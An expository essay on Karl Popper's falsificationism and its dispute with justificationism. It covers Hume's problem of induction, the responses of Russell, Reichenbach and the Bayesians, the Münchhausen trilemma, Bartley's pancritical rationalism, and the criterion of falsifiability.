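# Popper's Falsificationism and Justificationism: What Science Can Warrant About the Natural World

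## The problem of induction and the terms of the dispute

Falsificationism is an account of scientific method that the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) published in the 1930s and defended for the rest of his life. On this account, scientists propose a theory, deduce predictions from it, and then try to show by observation and experiment that it is false, rather than collecting support for it. Popper offered this as a replacement for justificationism, the view that a claim is rationally acceptable only if reasons or evidence support it, whether conclusively or to some degree. The strongest modern rival to Popper's account, Bayesian confirmation theory, keeps the idea of support and measures it in probabilities.

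The dispute is over what entitles anyone to rely on a scientific theory that goes beyond what people have observed, as any theory worth having does. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, applies to every pair of bodies in the universe, but astronomers have observed very few of them. "Warrant" is a neutral word for this entitlement, because the parties disagree about what it consists in. The knowledge in question is naturalistic knowledge, meaning knowledge of the world that people gain by the methods of the natural sciences. Using the term does not imply that nature is all there is.

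### Deduction, induction and a loaf of bread

Someone who knows that all bread nourishes, and that the thing on the table is bread, can deduce that it will nourish. In a deduction the premises entail the conclusion, so if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. But the conclusion adds nothing to what the premises already contained.

Without the general premise, the eater has only a memory of several thousand loaves, all of them nourishing. Inferring from that memory that the next loaf will nourish is an induction. So is inferring that all bread nourishes, which has the form of a universal law. Such a law is a statement about every case of a certain kind, including cases nobody has looked at. Induction in this broad sense is any inference whose conclusion goes beyond what its premises entail. Popper usually had in mind the inference from singular statements to universal ones,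 but the difficulty is the same for both.

An added premise can turn an induction into a deduction, but the person making the inference then needs a reason to believe that premise. In *The Problem of Induction*, the American philosopher Wesley Salmon imagines an urn from which someone has drawn several black balls, all licorice-flavoured. It does not follow that all the black balls in the urn taste of licorice, because somebody may have dropped in a black marble. If we add the premise that any two balls in this urn with the same colour have the same flavour, the conclusion follows, but all the uncertainty of the original inference now lies in that premise.

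### Hume's argument

The classic argument that no such reason exists comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume noticed that nobody could work out from the colour and texture of bread that it feeds people and not lions or tigers. We learn this from experience, and Hume asked how that experience leads us to expect that the next loaf will feed us too. The steps below are slightly shortened from the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Problem of Induction*.

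1. Every argument either proceeds by pure thought or relies on experience. (Hume's words are "demonstrative" and "probable".)
2. The step from past loaves to the next loaf presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers call this the Uniformity Principle.
3. Pure thought can prove only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in nature changing its course. One can perfectly well conceive of something that falls from the clouds, looks like snow, and tastes of salt or burns like fire. So pure thought cannot prove the Uniformity Principle.
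4. Arguments from experience all take the Uniformity Principle for granted. An argument from experience in favour of the principle would therefore assume the very thing it set out to prove.
5. So there is no argument for the principle, and without the principle no chain of reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one.
6. An inference with no chain of reasoning behind it is unjustified. The inference about bread is therefore unjustified.

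Much of the later disagreement is about step 6, which Hume may not have held. The *Enquiry* explicitly states step 5, that our conclusions from experience "are not founded on reasoning", and Hume explains them by custom or habit. Some recent scholars, including Don Garrett and David Owen, read the argument as a psychological account of how people form expectations, not a judgment about whether they ought to form them. Step 6 applies justificationism to induction, so someone who rejects justificationism can accept steps 1 to 5 without difficulty.

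Replying to Hume that science works uses induction to defend induction. Science has predicted eclipses and built engines, and no other method has a comparable record, but that record supports relying on science in the future only if past success is a guide to future success. Salmon compares this reply to that of a crystal gazer who, when a critic asks for credentials, looks into the crystal ball and announces that crystal gazing will be very successful from now on. If scientists may use their method to justify that same method, it is hard to see why the gazer may not. The problem remains when scientists test hypotheses instead of simply generalizing from repeated observations. A physicist who deduces predictions from a hypothesis and finds them true cannot deduce the hypothesis from them, because other hypotheses, incompatible with the first, would fit the same data.

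### Popper's version: a regress of principles

Popper thought Hume was right about the logic and restated the argument in his own form. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he considers a "principle of induction", a statement that would put inductive inferences into logically acceptable form. It would do for all of science what the premise about colours and flavours did for the urn. This principle cannot be a truth of logic, because inductions would then be deductions and there would be no problem. So it must be a claim about the world that could be false. It must also be universal, so it raises the same problem of justification as the laws it is meant to support. Justifying it from experience would require a higher-order principle of induction, which would require another in turn, and so on without end.

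The historian and philosopher of physics John Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, traces this argument to drafts from 1930–33, where Popper set out the hierarchy explicitly. Natural laws are about particular facts, a first-order principle is about natural laws, a second-order principle is about first-order principles, and so on. Norton also explains that Popper preferred the regress to Hume's circle because logicians of the time were wary of self-reference. Sentences like "This sentence is false" lead to contradiction, and Bertrand Russell had designed a language that excluded them. An opponent might have dismissed the circular version of Hume's problem as a defect of the same sort, but could not have dismissed the regress that way.

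The regress has a second advantage over Hume's circle, whether or not Popper intended it. The circle needs a single Uniformity Principle behind every induction, and that principle is hard to state. A person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far has no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty with an invented colour word, "grue", which applies to things that are green if someone observes them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make opposite predictions about emeralds first examined later. Nature cannot be uniform in both respects. Perhaps each induction instead rests on its own specific factual assumption, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*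 attributes to several writers. This removes Hume's circle but leaves Popper's regress, because each assumption needs inductive support from a further one. How bad that is remains open. Samir Okasha suggests that infinite regresses may be less bad than vicious circles, and Norton holds that this one ends harmlessly in particular facts.

Popper saw one way to stop the regress: declare the principle of induction true a priori (known independently of experience). Immanuel Kant had tried this with the principle of universal causation, but Popper did not think he had succeeded. Nor did Popper think it helped to claim only that laws are probable. Someone would still have to justify the claim that evidence of a given kind makes a law probable, and the regress would start again.

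### Two philosophers who kept induction

Russell agreed with Hume's reasoning but could not accept the result. His chapter *On Induction*, in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), starts with our expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow. We expect this because it has always risen, or because the laws of motion require it, but our only reason for trusting those laws tomorrow is that they have held so far. A chicken fed every day of its life has similar evidence that its owner will feed it again, but one day he wrings its neck instead. Russell then states a principle of induction in terms of probability. The more often things of sort A have been found with things of sort B, and never without them, the more probable it is that the next A will come with a B, and with enough cases the probability approaches certainty. Under the same principle, the general law that A always goes with B also becomes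 more probable with repetition, though it is less probable than the single next case.

Experience can neither refute nor prove this principle. A black swan does not refute it, because it may still have been probable, on the earlier evidence, that all swans are white, and a proof from experience fails for the reason Hume gave. Russell concluded that we must accept the principle "on the ground of its intrinsic evidence" or give up all justification for our expectations, and he chose to accept it. By 1948 he had replaced the single principle with five postulates, including one on "separable causal lines" and one that ruled out action at a distance. Norton objects that postulates with this much physics in them depend on the physics of the day, and that quantum mechanics casts doubt on the one about distance. Salmon objected that resting science on postulates nobody can justify makes scientific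 method a matter of faith. Russell had no obvious reply, since the only alternative he saw was to have no justification at all.

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction less directly. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from a 1938 book, he calls the two halves of Hume's argument pillars that had stood unshaken for two centuries. But he argues that Hume asked for too much. To justify an induction, we need only show that induction will succeed if anything will, not that its conclusion is true or even likely. He compares this to the case of a physician who cannot promise that surgery will save a gravely ill patient, but has good reason to operate because he knows that nothing else could.

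Reichenbach defined the aim of induction as finding the limit of a frequency. If an event has occurred *m* times in *n* observations, the inductive rule is to bet that its long-run frequency is close to *m*/*n*, and to revise the bet as *n* grows. If the frequency has a limit, the rule must eventually come as close to it as we like, because that is what having a limit means. If it has no limit, no method could find one, so nothing is lost by trying. The world may be too disorderly for prediction, but we can know in advance that the rule works if there is a limit to find.

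The proof is sound but establishes very little, because endless other rules share the same guarantee. One such rule estimates the limit as *m*/*n* minus 50/*n* (or as zero, where that is negative). After 90 white balls in 100 draws, Reichenbach's rule gives 0.90 and the other gives 0.40, yet both converge on the same limit because 50/*n* shrinks towards zero. Reichenbach knew about such rivals and replied that the plain rule is simpler to handle and carries the smallest risk. But simplicity is no reason to expect the plain rule to be nearer the truth after 100 draws, and people have to act on finite samples like this one. Norton adds that scientists use induction because they trust it, not as a desperate patient accepts surgery. Reichenbach's argument gives them no ground for that trust. Reichenbach himself acknowledged that "we cannot justify" the belief that induction will succeed, though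 as sociologists we may be glad that people have it.

### Knowledge as verification

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists active in the 1920s and 1930s, approached the matter by asking which statements have meaning. It held that metaphysics was "cognitively empty and meaningless" rather than false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* puts it. Its test for meaning is known as verificationism. Moritz Schlick required that a genuine statement be conclusively verifiable, and Friedrich Waismann wrote that if there is no possible way to determine whether a statement is true, it has no meaning whatsoever.

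This ties knowledge so tightly to justification that it excludes scientific laws, since no finite number of loaves can verify "all bread nourishes". Schlick accepted the consequence. He held that natural laws are prescriptions for forming statements, not statements themselves, so they need no justification and the problem of induction does not arise. Popper objected that the positivists, "in their anxiety to annihilate metaphysics, annihilate natural science along with it." The criticism had some effect, and Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Circle, conceded in 1937 that excluding laws had been a mistake. Reichenbach had already loosened the demand by asking only for verification to some degree of probability.

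### Two answers

Everyone discussed so far agrees with Hume that no argument lets us safely infer the unobserved from the observed. The remaining question is whether science needs such an argument.

One answer is to keep evidential support and measure it by probability. On this view a good theory need not be certain, and no experiment will make it so, but experiments can make it more or less likely, and a rational person believes it and acts on it accordingly. The notation is short:

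- P(*h*) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis *h* before the evidence comes in.
- P(*h*|*e*) is the posterior, the probability of *h* given the evidence *e*.
- Bayes' theorem connects them: P(*h*|*e*) = P(*e*|*h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*), where P(*e*|*h*), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if *h* is true.

Bayes's theorem is mathematics and involves no induction, so Hume's problem does not apply to it. The problem applies instead to the prior probability, which the calculation requires but does not provide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, philosophers have largely abandoned the search for a prior that reason alone could supply. Many Bayesians accept this. Colin Howson, for example, holds that inductive reasoning, like deduction, is sound given appropriate premises, and that nobody should have expected it to produce the premises as well. This weakens Popper's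 claim that probability merely restarts the regress, since Bayesians like Howson do not try to justify the starting point.

The other answer, Popper's, is to give up the idea that observation can support a theory, whether as certain or as probable. In *The Problem of Induction*, Popper (1953) describes three principles that seem to clash: observation cannot justify a law, science uses laws everywhere, and only observation and experiment may decide which laws science accepts. They stop clashing if acceptance is always tentative. One poisonous loaf deductively entails that not all bread nourishes, although no number of nourishing loaves entails that all bread does. Observation can therefore count against theories but never support them, and a scientist can prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's because accepted observations contradict Newton's and not Einstein's. Popper also went further than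 Hume by denying that scientists ever use induction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes; he held that what looks like induction is trial and error. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, he allows that observations may suggest a guess but denies that anyone infers the guess from them. Russell had warned that without an answer to Hume there would be "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity", and that we could condemn the lunatic who believes he is a poached egg only for being in a minority. Popper replied that both the lunatic and the scientist are guessing, but that the lunatic's guess may be one that observation easily refutes, while the scientist's has stood up to severe tests.

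## Justificationism and the arguments against it

Justificationism forbids people to accept claims that no reasons or evidence support, but does not oblige them to accept every claim that has support. Russell thought nobody could do without this requirement, and Popper could describe the scientist as a guesser because he had dropped it. William Bartley, an American philosopher who had studied under Popper, named it in *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962). Cíntora (2024), in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined*, gives as an example the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford's rule that it is "wrong, always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

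Justificationism has a strict form, which requires proof, and a weak form, which accepts inconclusive support, whether people call it confirmation, probability or good reasons. Schlick's demand for conclusive verification was strict, while Russell's principle of induction and Bayesian confirmation theory belong to the weak form. The British philosopher David Miller (2007) rejects both forms in *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice*. Hardly anyone now defends the strict form for scientific laws, so an argument against justificationism achieves little unless it also works against the weak form.

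Justificationists need not believe in certainty. Fallibilism is the view that any belief about the world may turn out to be false, however good the evidence for it. It conflicts with the strict form of justificationism, because a proved claim could not turn out to be false, but it is compatible with the weak form. A doctor who concludes from a blood test that her patient is 95 per cent likely to have an infection accepts that she may be wrong, but still relies on the test as evidence for her conclusion. Popper agreed that we may always be wrong, but denied that such evidence supports the conclusion.

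### The trilemma

The main argument that no claim can meet the justificationist's requirement comes from the ancient sceptics. Lam (2007), in *A Justification For Popper's Non-Justificationism*, quotes it from Sextus Empiricus, who wrote in the second or third century. The German philosopher Hans Albert revived it in the 1960s and named it after Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Its premises are these:

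1. A reason for a claim is always another claim.
2. A reason supports a claim only if it is itself justified.
3. So anyone who justifies a claim must also justify the reason for it, then the reason for that reason, and so on.
4. Such a chain goes on for ever, or returns to a claim it already contains, or stops at a claim with no reason behind it.
5. None of these will do. On an endless chain there is no point from which to begin. In a circle, people assume the claim in order to establish it. And if someone simply stops at an assumption, an opponent may assume the opposite with equal right.
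6. So no claim is justified.

The argument applies to the weak form too, because a reason that makes a claim merely probable also needs a reason behind it.

Many philosophers tried to stop the chain of justification by finding statements that need no support. Empiricists thought the senses could supply them. Sextus had already objected that a boat looks small and still from a distance but large and moving from close by, and that we cannot tell from the senses which appearance to trust. Others relied on the intellect and took Euclid's axioms as their model. But mathematicians later worked out consistent geometries in which one of those axioms fails, and the geometry of actual space became a question for physics.

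The German philosopher Jakob Friedrich Fries (1773–1843) had a slightly different trilemma, with perceptual experience in place of circular reasoning. He thought experience could justify a statement without being a statement itself, which amounts to denying premise 1. Popper replied in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that an experience may lead someone to accept a statement, but can no more justify it than thumping the table can. On Popper's account, testing stops at statements investigators are prepared to agree on, and starts again if somebody disputes them.

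Anyone who accepts both justificationism and the trilemma must conclude that no claim is rationally acceptable, and Sextus did recommend suspending judgement about everything. Popper accepted the trilemma but rejected justificationism. The resulting view, critical rationalism, holds that being rational means being open to criticism rather than having supporting reasons. Falsificationism applies critical rationalism to empirical science, where criticism takes the form of tests.

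### Three ways to keep justification

Other philosophers deny one of the premises and keep justification. Moderate foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without any argument, though not beyond doubt. Among Popper's followers, Alan Musgrave comes closest to this position. As Sepetyi (2020) explains in *Non-justificationism and the negativist legend about Karl Popper's philosophy*, Musgrave holds that seeing a cat is a good reason to believe that there is a cat, and that beliefs from perception or other people's testimony are justified by default until someone finds a serious reason against them. Sepetyi objects that this principle is neither a perception nor testimony, and that nobody could test it with perceptions and testimony alone. He adds that real criticism also relies on economy, elegance and common sense, so the list of default beliefs would have to grow much longer.

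Coherentists deny that justification runs in a chain. They say that a belief is justified by how well it fits with everything else a person believes, much as the answers in a crossword support one another. The usual objection is that a set of beliefs can be coherent and still false, like the story in a well-made novel. Reliabilists, among them the American philosopher Alvin Goldman, deny premise 2. They say that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, such as good eyesight in daylight, even if the believer cannot show that the process is reliable. Induction would then justify beliefs as long as the world is orderly enough. Reliabilism stops the regress, but it is little help to a scientist who wants to find out whether her method is reliable.

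None of these replies is obviously wrong, so the trilemma alone does not refute weak justificationism. Critical rationalists also need starting points. They must use other statements to criticise a theory, and if those statements had to survive criticism first, there would be an infinite regress of what Sepetyi calls "criticizers". Bartley answered that critics may use any statement that nobody currently finds fault with, and may reopen it later. This is very close to Musgrave's position. Both would accept that there is a cat on the mat when somebody sees one and nobody has a reason to doubt it, and they differ mostly over whether to call the belief justified. The difference matters more for scientific laws, because nobody can simply see that a law is true.

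### How Popper gave up justification

Popper began as a justificationist, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on critical rationalism. In *Die beiden Grundprobleme der Erkenntnistheorie* ("The Two Fundamental Problems of the Theory of Knowledge"), which he wrote in 1932–33, he still thought the task of scientific method was to establish which statements are true and which are false. He argued that true observation reports could prove universal statements false but never true or even probable, so he called universal statements "fictions".

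This view had three problems. Observation reports can be mistaken, so they do not prove anything. Reichenbach pointed out that people can always rescue a theory from a conflicting observation by adding a suitable assumption. Popper also could not separate theories he considered scientific, such as those of the Würzburg school of experimental psychology, from those of Freud and Adler, which he did not. All of these theories were fictions, and only a proof or a refutation could have distinguished them.

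In *Logik der Forschung* (1934), the German original of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper asked what rules scientists should follow if they want knowledge to grow, rather than how they establish truths. Under these rules, they accept observation reports only provisionally and do not protect theories with ad hoc assumptions.

The new book apparently still contained one justificationist idea, that a statement is true or false only if it has been proved or refuted. This idea fits badly with a method of guessing at truths that nobody can prove. Popper gave it up because of the Polish logician Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, whether or not anyone can prove it. Popper could then say, as Lam notes, that a theory may be true even if nobody believes it or has any reason to, and that scientists who search for the truth may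 not know when they have found it.

### "Accept only what is justified"

After writing about science in *Logik der Forschung*, Popper turned to rationality in general in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he argued that justificationism fails its own test. Its principle is to discard any assumption that neither argument nor experience can support. But arguments and evidence for this principle would persuade only people who already take arguments and evidence seriously. So nobody can support the principle without assuming it, and by its own standard we should discard it.

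This argument works against someone who applies the principle to every assumption, but not against someone who requires evidence only for claims about the natural world, because the requirement itself is not such a claim. It also fails against Russell, who openly made an exception for the principle of induction. These more limited views are consistent, but the people who hold them have to explain why others may not make their own exceptions.

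Popper had the same difficulty. He conceded that nobody can argue a person into listening to arguments, and that his own rationalism therefore rested on "an irrational faith in reason". He defended choosing rationalism on moral grounds, because he thought that people who give up argument end up using violence. Lam repeats Popper's story of a young National Socialist who told him, shortly before 1933, "I don't argue: I shoot!"

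Bartley had already come across this concession in religious philosophy, where believers used it to defend themselves. They argued that logic forces everyone to make an irrational commitment somewhere, so a Christian may make whatever commitment he likes, and nobody has the right to criticise him for it. Philosophers call this the *tu quoque*, or "you too", argument. If the argument is sound, a rationalist cannot object to any belief that its holder declares to be fundamental.

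Bartley's solution was to drop the faith. On his view, being rational means holding every position open to criticism, including this one, so rationalists are not committed to anything. He called this comprehensively critical rationalism, and later pancritical rationalism. People can criticize a position by testing it against experience, comparing it with its rivals, checking it for consistency, and asking whether it solves the problem it was meant to solve. The "you too" argument then fails, because the rationalist protects nothing from criticism and can object to people who protect their own positions.

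Popper toned down his wording in later editions. According to Taliga's *On comprehensively critical rationalism, relativism, and fake criticism* (2026), he had based the critical attitude on "an irrational decision", but revised the passage to say that it results from an "(at least tentative) act of faith". But Popper never fully adopted Bartley's version. At a seminar in Kyoto in 1992, he said that critical rationalism was an attitude, not a theory, and so was neither true nor false and could not be replaced by a theory.

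### Arguments that use what they attack

Any defence of justification seems to assume what it sets out to defend, and an argument that assumes its own conclusion begs the question and establishes nothing. In *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (2007), Miller argues that attacks on reason do not have this fault, even though they use reason. An argument that assumes a claim and derives its opposite refutes that claim by *reductio ad absurdum*.

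Suppose a physicist tests the law that heated metals expand in proportion to the rise in temperature, using a mercury thermometer that depends on a law of the same kind. If the results agree with the law, a critic can object that the physicist assumed it. That objection doesn't protect the law when the results conflict with it, because something must be wrong even if the law is assumed. This is why Miller calls a falsification decisive and a confirmation often question-begging, although a conflicting result may also come from misreading the thermometer.

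Miller applies the same reasoning to logic. The physicist Oliver Heaviside said that logic is invincible because one must use logic to criticise it. Miller answers that nobody thinks physics is invincible on the grounds that one must use physics to defeat physics. An absurd rule, such as that any statement follows from any other, can be used against itself. Starting from a true statement, we can use the rule to derive that the same statement is false. The rule is therefore invalid, since it leads from a truth to a falsehood, and we needed no better rule to derive the falsehood. Miller admits that this does not completely solve the problem, because it shows only that if the rule is valid then it is invalid. We need another rule to conclude that it is simply invalid.

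The argument is less convincing for the law of non-contradiction, which says that a statement cannot be both true and false. A *reductio* works only on people who think a contradiction is a fault. Bartley accepted that criticism presupposes this law, and Cíntora concludes that it is in effect a dogma. Miller's charge that justifying arguments beg the question also needs qualification. The premises of any valid deduction already contain its conclusion, yet people learn from Euclid's proofs because they had not seen what the axioms implied. Miller could reply that they learn what follows from the axioms, not that it is true. But the premises of an inconclusive argument do not contain its conclusion. Miller has to rely on Popper's regress to show that such an argument also begs the question. In this regress, every claim that evidence of some kind supports a theory needs support of its own.

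### Whether the repaired view is open to criticism

Several critics tried to show that Bartley's requirement cannot apply to everything, or to itself. John Watkins, another philosopher close to Popper, offered sentences such as "I am more than three years old" as examples of statements that nobody could criticise. His best example, published in 1971, was an English sentence of exactly nineteen words stating that at least one such sentence was written before 1980. The usual reply is that people can check these statements, and that a statement can be open to criticism even if the criticism fails.

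Watkins also accused Bartley of playing "heads I win, tails you lose", since the view stands if nobody finds a good criticism of it, and finding one only confirms Bartley's claim that it is open to criticism. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a good criticism would show that the view is wrong. Bartley made openness to criticism a condition for holding a position rationally, not a reason for keeping one that has been refuted.

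The American philosopher John Post found a more serious problem, a paradox that Bartley himself restated. Let A be the claim that all positions are open to criticism, and let B be the claim that A is open to criticism. B follows from A. Suppose someone criticises B by showing that it is false. Then A is also false, because a true claim cannot have a false consequence. But showing that A is false is a way of criticising A, so A is open to criticism and B is true. Any successful criticism of B therefore proves B. So B is not open to criticism, and A must be false because it says that all positions are.

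Bartley compared this to the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and hoped that the devices logicians use against the liar would work here too. Post replied that whether people can criticise something depends partly on what they know at the time, which is not a matter of logic. Miller answered that a rationalist needs to hold positions open to criticism, not every statement that follows from them. Taliga gave the simplest answer, pointing out that Bartley had assumed that being open to criticism means being open to refutation. If it only means that people can draw out a claim's consequences and check them against things they value, such as truth, then B can be both true and open to criticism, just as an innocent person can be put on trial.

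Cíntora accepts that this removes the paradox, but thinks it allows too many beliefs to count as rational. He imagines a creationist who examines his literal reading of Genesis, finds a great deal of evidence against it, and explains all of it away with ad hoc assumptions. If the creationist values agreement with scripture above avoiding such assumptions, his belief survives his own criticism. Taliga calls this fake criticism because it aims to save the belief, and says that real criticism requires norms such as charity towards opponents and a willingness to be wrong. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that openness to criticism is not enough for rationality, which also depends heavily on norms that critical rationalists say nobody can justify.

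Hauptli (1991), in *A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism*, argued that Bartley's rationalists must hold every criticism tentatively, but cannot do so with one that persuades them to give up rationalism. Once they give it up, they no longer hold anything open to further criticism. Bartley had anticipated something like this when he compared his rationalist to a democracy, which can vote to abolish itself. His theory describes how rationalists behave, so it is hard to see why it should cover people who have stopped being rationalists.

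Even if one of these objections succeeded, it would show only that a few statements are beyond criticism, not that evidence supports any theory, so it would not restore justificationism. Joseph Agassi, another of Popper's students, gave the debate less weight. He thought that the sceptics had already forced everyone to accept a lower standard of rationality than proof, and that people should spend their time improving their reasoning instead of defending it.

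### Whether any good reasons are left

Miller takes the rejection of justification further than anyone else in this tradition. He calls justification "neither possible, nor useful, nor necessary". He asks what use good reasons are if they do not settle whether a claim is true. He also thinks scientists do not need them, since a single false consequence is enough to classify a hypothesis as false. When someone asks "Why do you think that?", his critical rationalist answers "What is wrong with thinking that?" Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Miller describes most human knowledge as "unjustified untrue unbelief", because nobody has justified it, much of it is at best roughly true, and it consists of public statements rather than states of mind.

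The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems to let someone declare any unrefuted theory true, including a suitably modest version of astrology. Miller relies on people's interest in the truth to prevent this, but medieval scholastics had that interest too. The entry also argues that explaining more, or solving a problem better, is a good reason in the ordinary sense to prefer a theory, even if it does not make the theory more probable.

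Sepetyi argues that Popper never went as far as Miller. In a 1981 lecture, Popper said that in rational discussion we try "to weigh up our reasons for and against a theory". He rejected what he called positive reasons, meaning reasons to hold a universal theory true or probable. But he accepted critical reasons, which are reasons to prefer one theory to another because it has stood up to criticism better. Miller considers these passages lapses and says that there are no negative reasons either.

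Sepetyi also thinks Miller is wrong. When a theory implies something that looks false, logic shows that the theory and the contrary report cannot both be true, but it does not determine which to give up. People decide by considering what they would lose either way and how plausible it is, which is weighing reasons. The fact that A has survived criticism better than B also does not imply that A is nearer the truth. Even to conclude that it is reasonable to believe A is nearer the truth, a person needs a further premise about when such beliefs are reasonable, and that is a premise about good reasons. Musgrave accepts such a premise because he thinks one can justify believing a theory without justifying the theory itself. Miller regards this as a return to justificationism.

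Sepetyi seems to be right about Popper, and his reading makes critical rationalism less extreme than its reputation suggests. It allows that there are good reasons for many everyday and historical claims, for instance that the Earth is round rather than cubic. If there are only two possibilities, a reason to prefer one is also a reason to believe it. A universal theory is different because nobody can list all its rivals. A physicist may have excellent critical reasons to prefer Einstein's theory of gravitation to Newton's, but still have no reason to think that Einstein's is better than the theories nobody has thought of yet.

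## Falsifiability and what happens when a prediction fails

Most critical reasons for giving up a scientific theory come from failed predictions. For example, a report of one white raven in the New York zoo contradicts the law that all ravens are black. If a theory entails a prediction, and the prediction is false, then the theory is false, an inference logicians call *modus tollens*.

A scientific law amounts to a prohibition. "All ravens are black" means that no ravens are any other colour, and the law of conservation of energy means, among other things, that there are no perpetual motion machines. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, calls a theory falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible report of an observation. The reports it rules out are its potential falsifiers. The theory implies nothing about whether the others are true, so agreement with them may be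 worth very little. For example, a circle passes through any three points that are not in a straight line, so "All planets move in circles" agrees with almost any three positions of a planet, and it takes a fourth to contradict it.

A falsifiable claim need not be false. The claims that the Earth is flat and that it is round are both falsifiable, but only the first is false. Popper was troubled that the theories of Freud and Adler seemed to rule out nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of two men, one of whom drowns a child while the other gives his life to save one. A Freudian could explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation, so neither could count against the theory. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later disputed this. Freud had traced paranoia to repressed homosexuality, and Grünbaum argued that paranoia should therefore become rarer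 as people grow more tolerant of homosexuality, a prediction researchers can check.

### Basic statements

Popper called the reports that can contradict a theory basic statements. They have the form "there is a so-and-so at this place and time" and concern events that other people could also observe. No basic statement follows from a law alone, since "all swans are white" does not imply that there is a swan anywhere. A prediction also requires an initial condition, such as "there is a swan on this lake now". The report "there is a swan on this lake now and it is not white" would falsify the law.

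Basic statements are not certain either. "Here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone can see at a glance, because "glass" and "water" refer to things that behave in regular ways, and further tests could show that the liquid is not water. Logically, such reports can always be tested further, so investigators stop when they decide to accept one, as Popper argued in his reply to Fries.

Popper compares this decision to the verdict of a jury. The jurors answer a specific question of fact, under rules meant to bring out the truth, and the judge then applies the law to their answer. The verdict does not prove the fact, and a court may later quash it. In the same chapter he compares science to a building on piles above a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles deeper once they think the piles will hold the structure for the time being, though they have not reached solid ground.

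Popper accepts a falsification only if the effect is reproducible and a low-level hypothesis describing it has itself survived tests, so a few stray reports are not enough. He does not always require the effect to actually be repeated. Someone who goes to the zoo to check on the white ravens and hears that they have died can still question witnesses and look at documents.

Reichenbach objected that refutation is therefore less purely deductive than Popper claimed. As Norton explains the objection, no observation is certain, so a refutation can only be as probable as the evidence behind it. Popper could reply that the step from the report to the refutation is still deductive, and that accepting the report is a decision, not an inference. But jurors normally decide by weighing evidence, and an astronomer deciding whether to trust a reading seems to do the same. Popper describes a procedure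 for accepting reports but denies that following it gives anyone grounds for thinking them true. Justificationists will find this the weakest point in his account.

### What the criterion leaves out

Some statements have no potential falsifiers. One example is "There are white ravens", which specifies no place or time. A single white raven would verify it, but nobody can search all of space and time to show that there are none. Popper classed such pure existence claims as metaphysical, by which he meant that they are untestable but still meaningful.

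Chemists do, however, look for elements they have reason to think exist. Popper discusses element 72, now called hafnium, which chemists had failed to find until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. The claim that the element exists was untestable on its own, but as part of Bohr's theory it helped produce predictions that could fail.

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected to falsifiability as a criterion of meaning in *Problems and Changes in the Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950). The negation of a law is an existence claim, so a statement can be falsifiable when its negation is not. For example, "all ravens are black" is falsifiable, but "some raven is not black" is not. Under this criterion, a meaningful statement could have a meaningless negation, which is absurd. A second objection is that joining any nonsense to a law with "and" produces a falsifiable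 statement, because the law is falsifiable.

Popper answered that his test was for whether a statement is scientific, not whether it has meaning, and that a scientific statement can have an unscientific negation without absurdity. On the second point, he conceded that even Newton's theory may contain metaphysical elements and that no fixed rule will remove them. The first answer succeeds, though it has the odd result that "there is a white raven in this cage" is scientific but "there are white ravens", which follows from it, is not. Popper accepted this because tautologies such as "it will rain or not rain" also follow from the statement about the cage, and nobody calls them empirical.

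Probability statements gave Popper more trouble, because physics is full of them. Suppose a coin lands heads twenty times in a row. A fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of doing this, but the hypothesis that the coin is fair does not rule it out, and we should even expect such a run in a long enough series of tosses. Popper admitted that no finite number of tosses can contradict a probability statement, and that this looked like "a fatal blow" to his ideas about method.

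Popper's solution was a practical rule that scientists treat extremely improbable outcomes as if the hypothesis prohibited them. Without a rule like this, people could explain any regularity as luck. Popper shows how one might do this even for gravity. One could assume that particles move at random and calculate how long it would take before all the particles in some region happened to move as the law of gravity requires. The time is enormous but finite, so one could "explain" the law by supposing that the universe is old enough.

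Every exact sequence of heads and tails in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has the same probability, one in 2<sup>1000</sup>, so a scientist who rejected a hypothesis whenever something improbable happened would have to reject it whatever happened. She has to say beforehand which kind of outcome will count against it, such as 600 heads or more, which a fair coin would produce in fewer than one series in a billion. Logic does not determine where to draw the line, and Popper came to regard this as a problem for mathematical statistics. For probabilistic theories such as quantum mechanics, then, whether an experiment counts as a refutation depends partly on a convention.

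### Ad hoc rescues and Duhem's problem

As Reichenbach pointed out, a scientist can always rescue a theory from a failed prediction by adding an assumption. A scientist can also rescue it by changing a definition, or by doubting the experimenter or the person who derived the prediction. Popper agreed that none of these moves is illogical. He concluded that whether a theory is empirical depends on how people treat it as well as on its logical form, and he laid down rules for treating it. The most important is that scientists may add an auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system more falsifiable; an assumption that only removes the conflict with the evidence is ad hoc.

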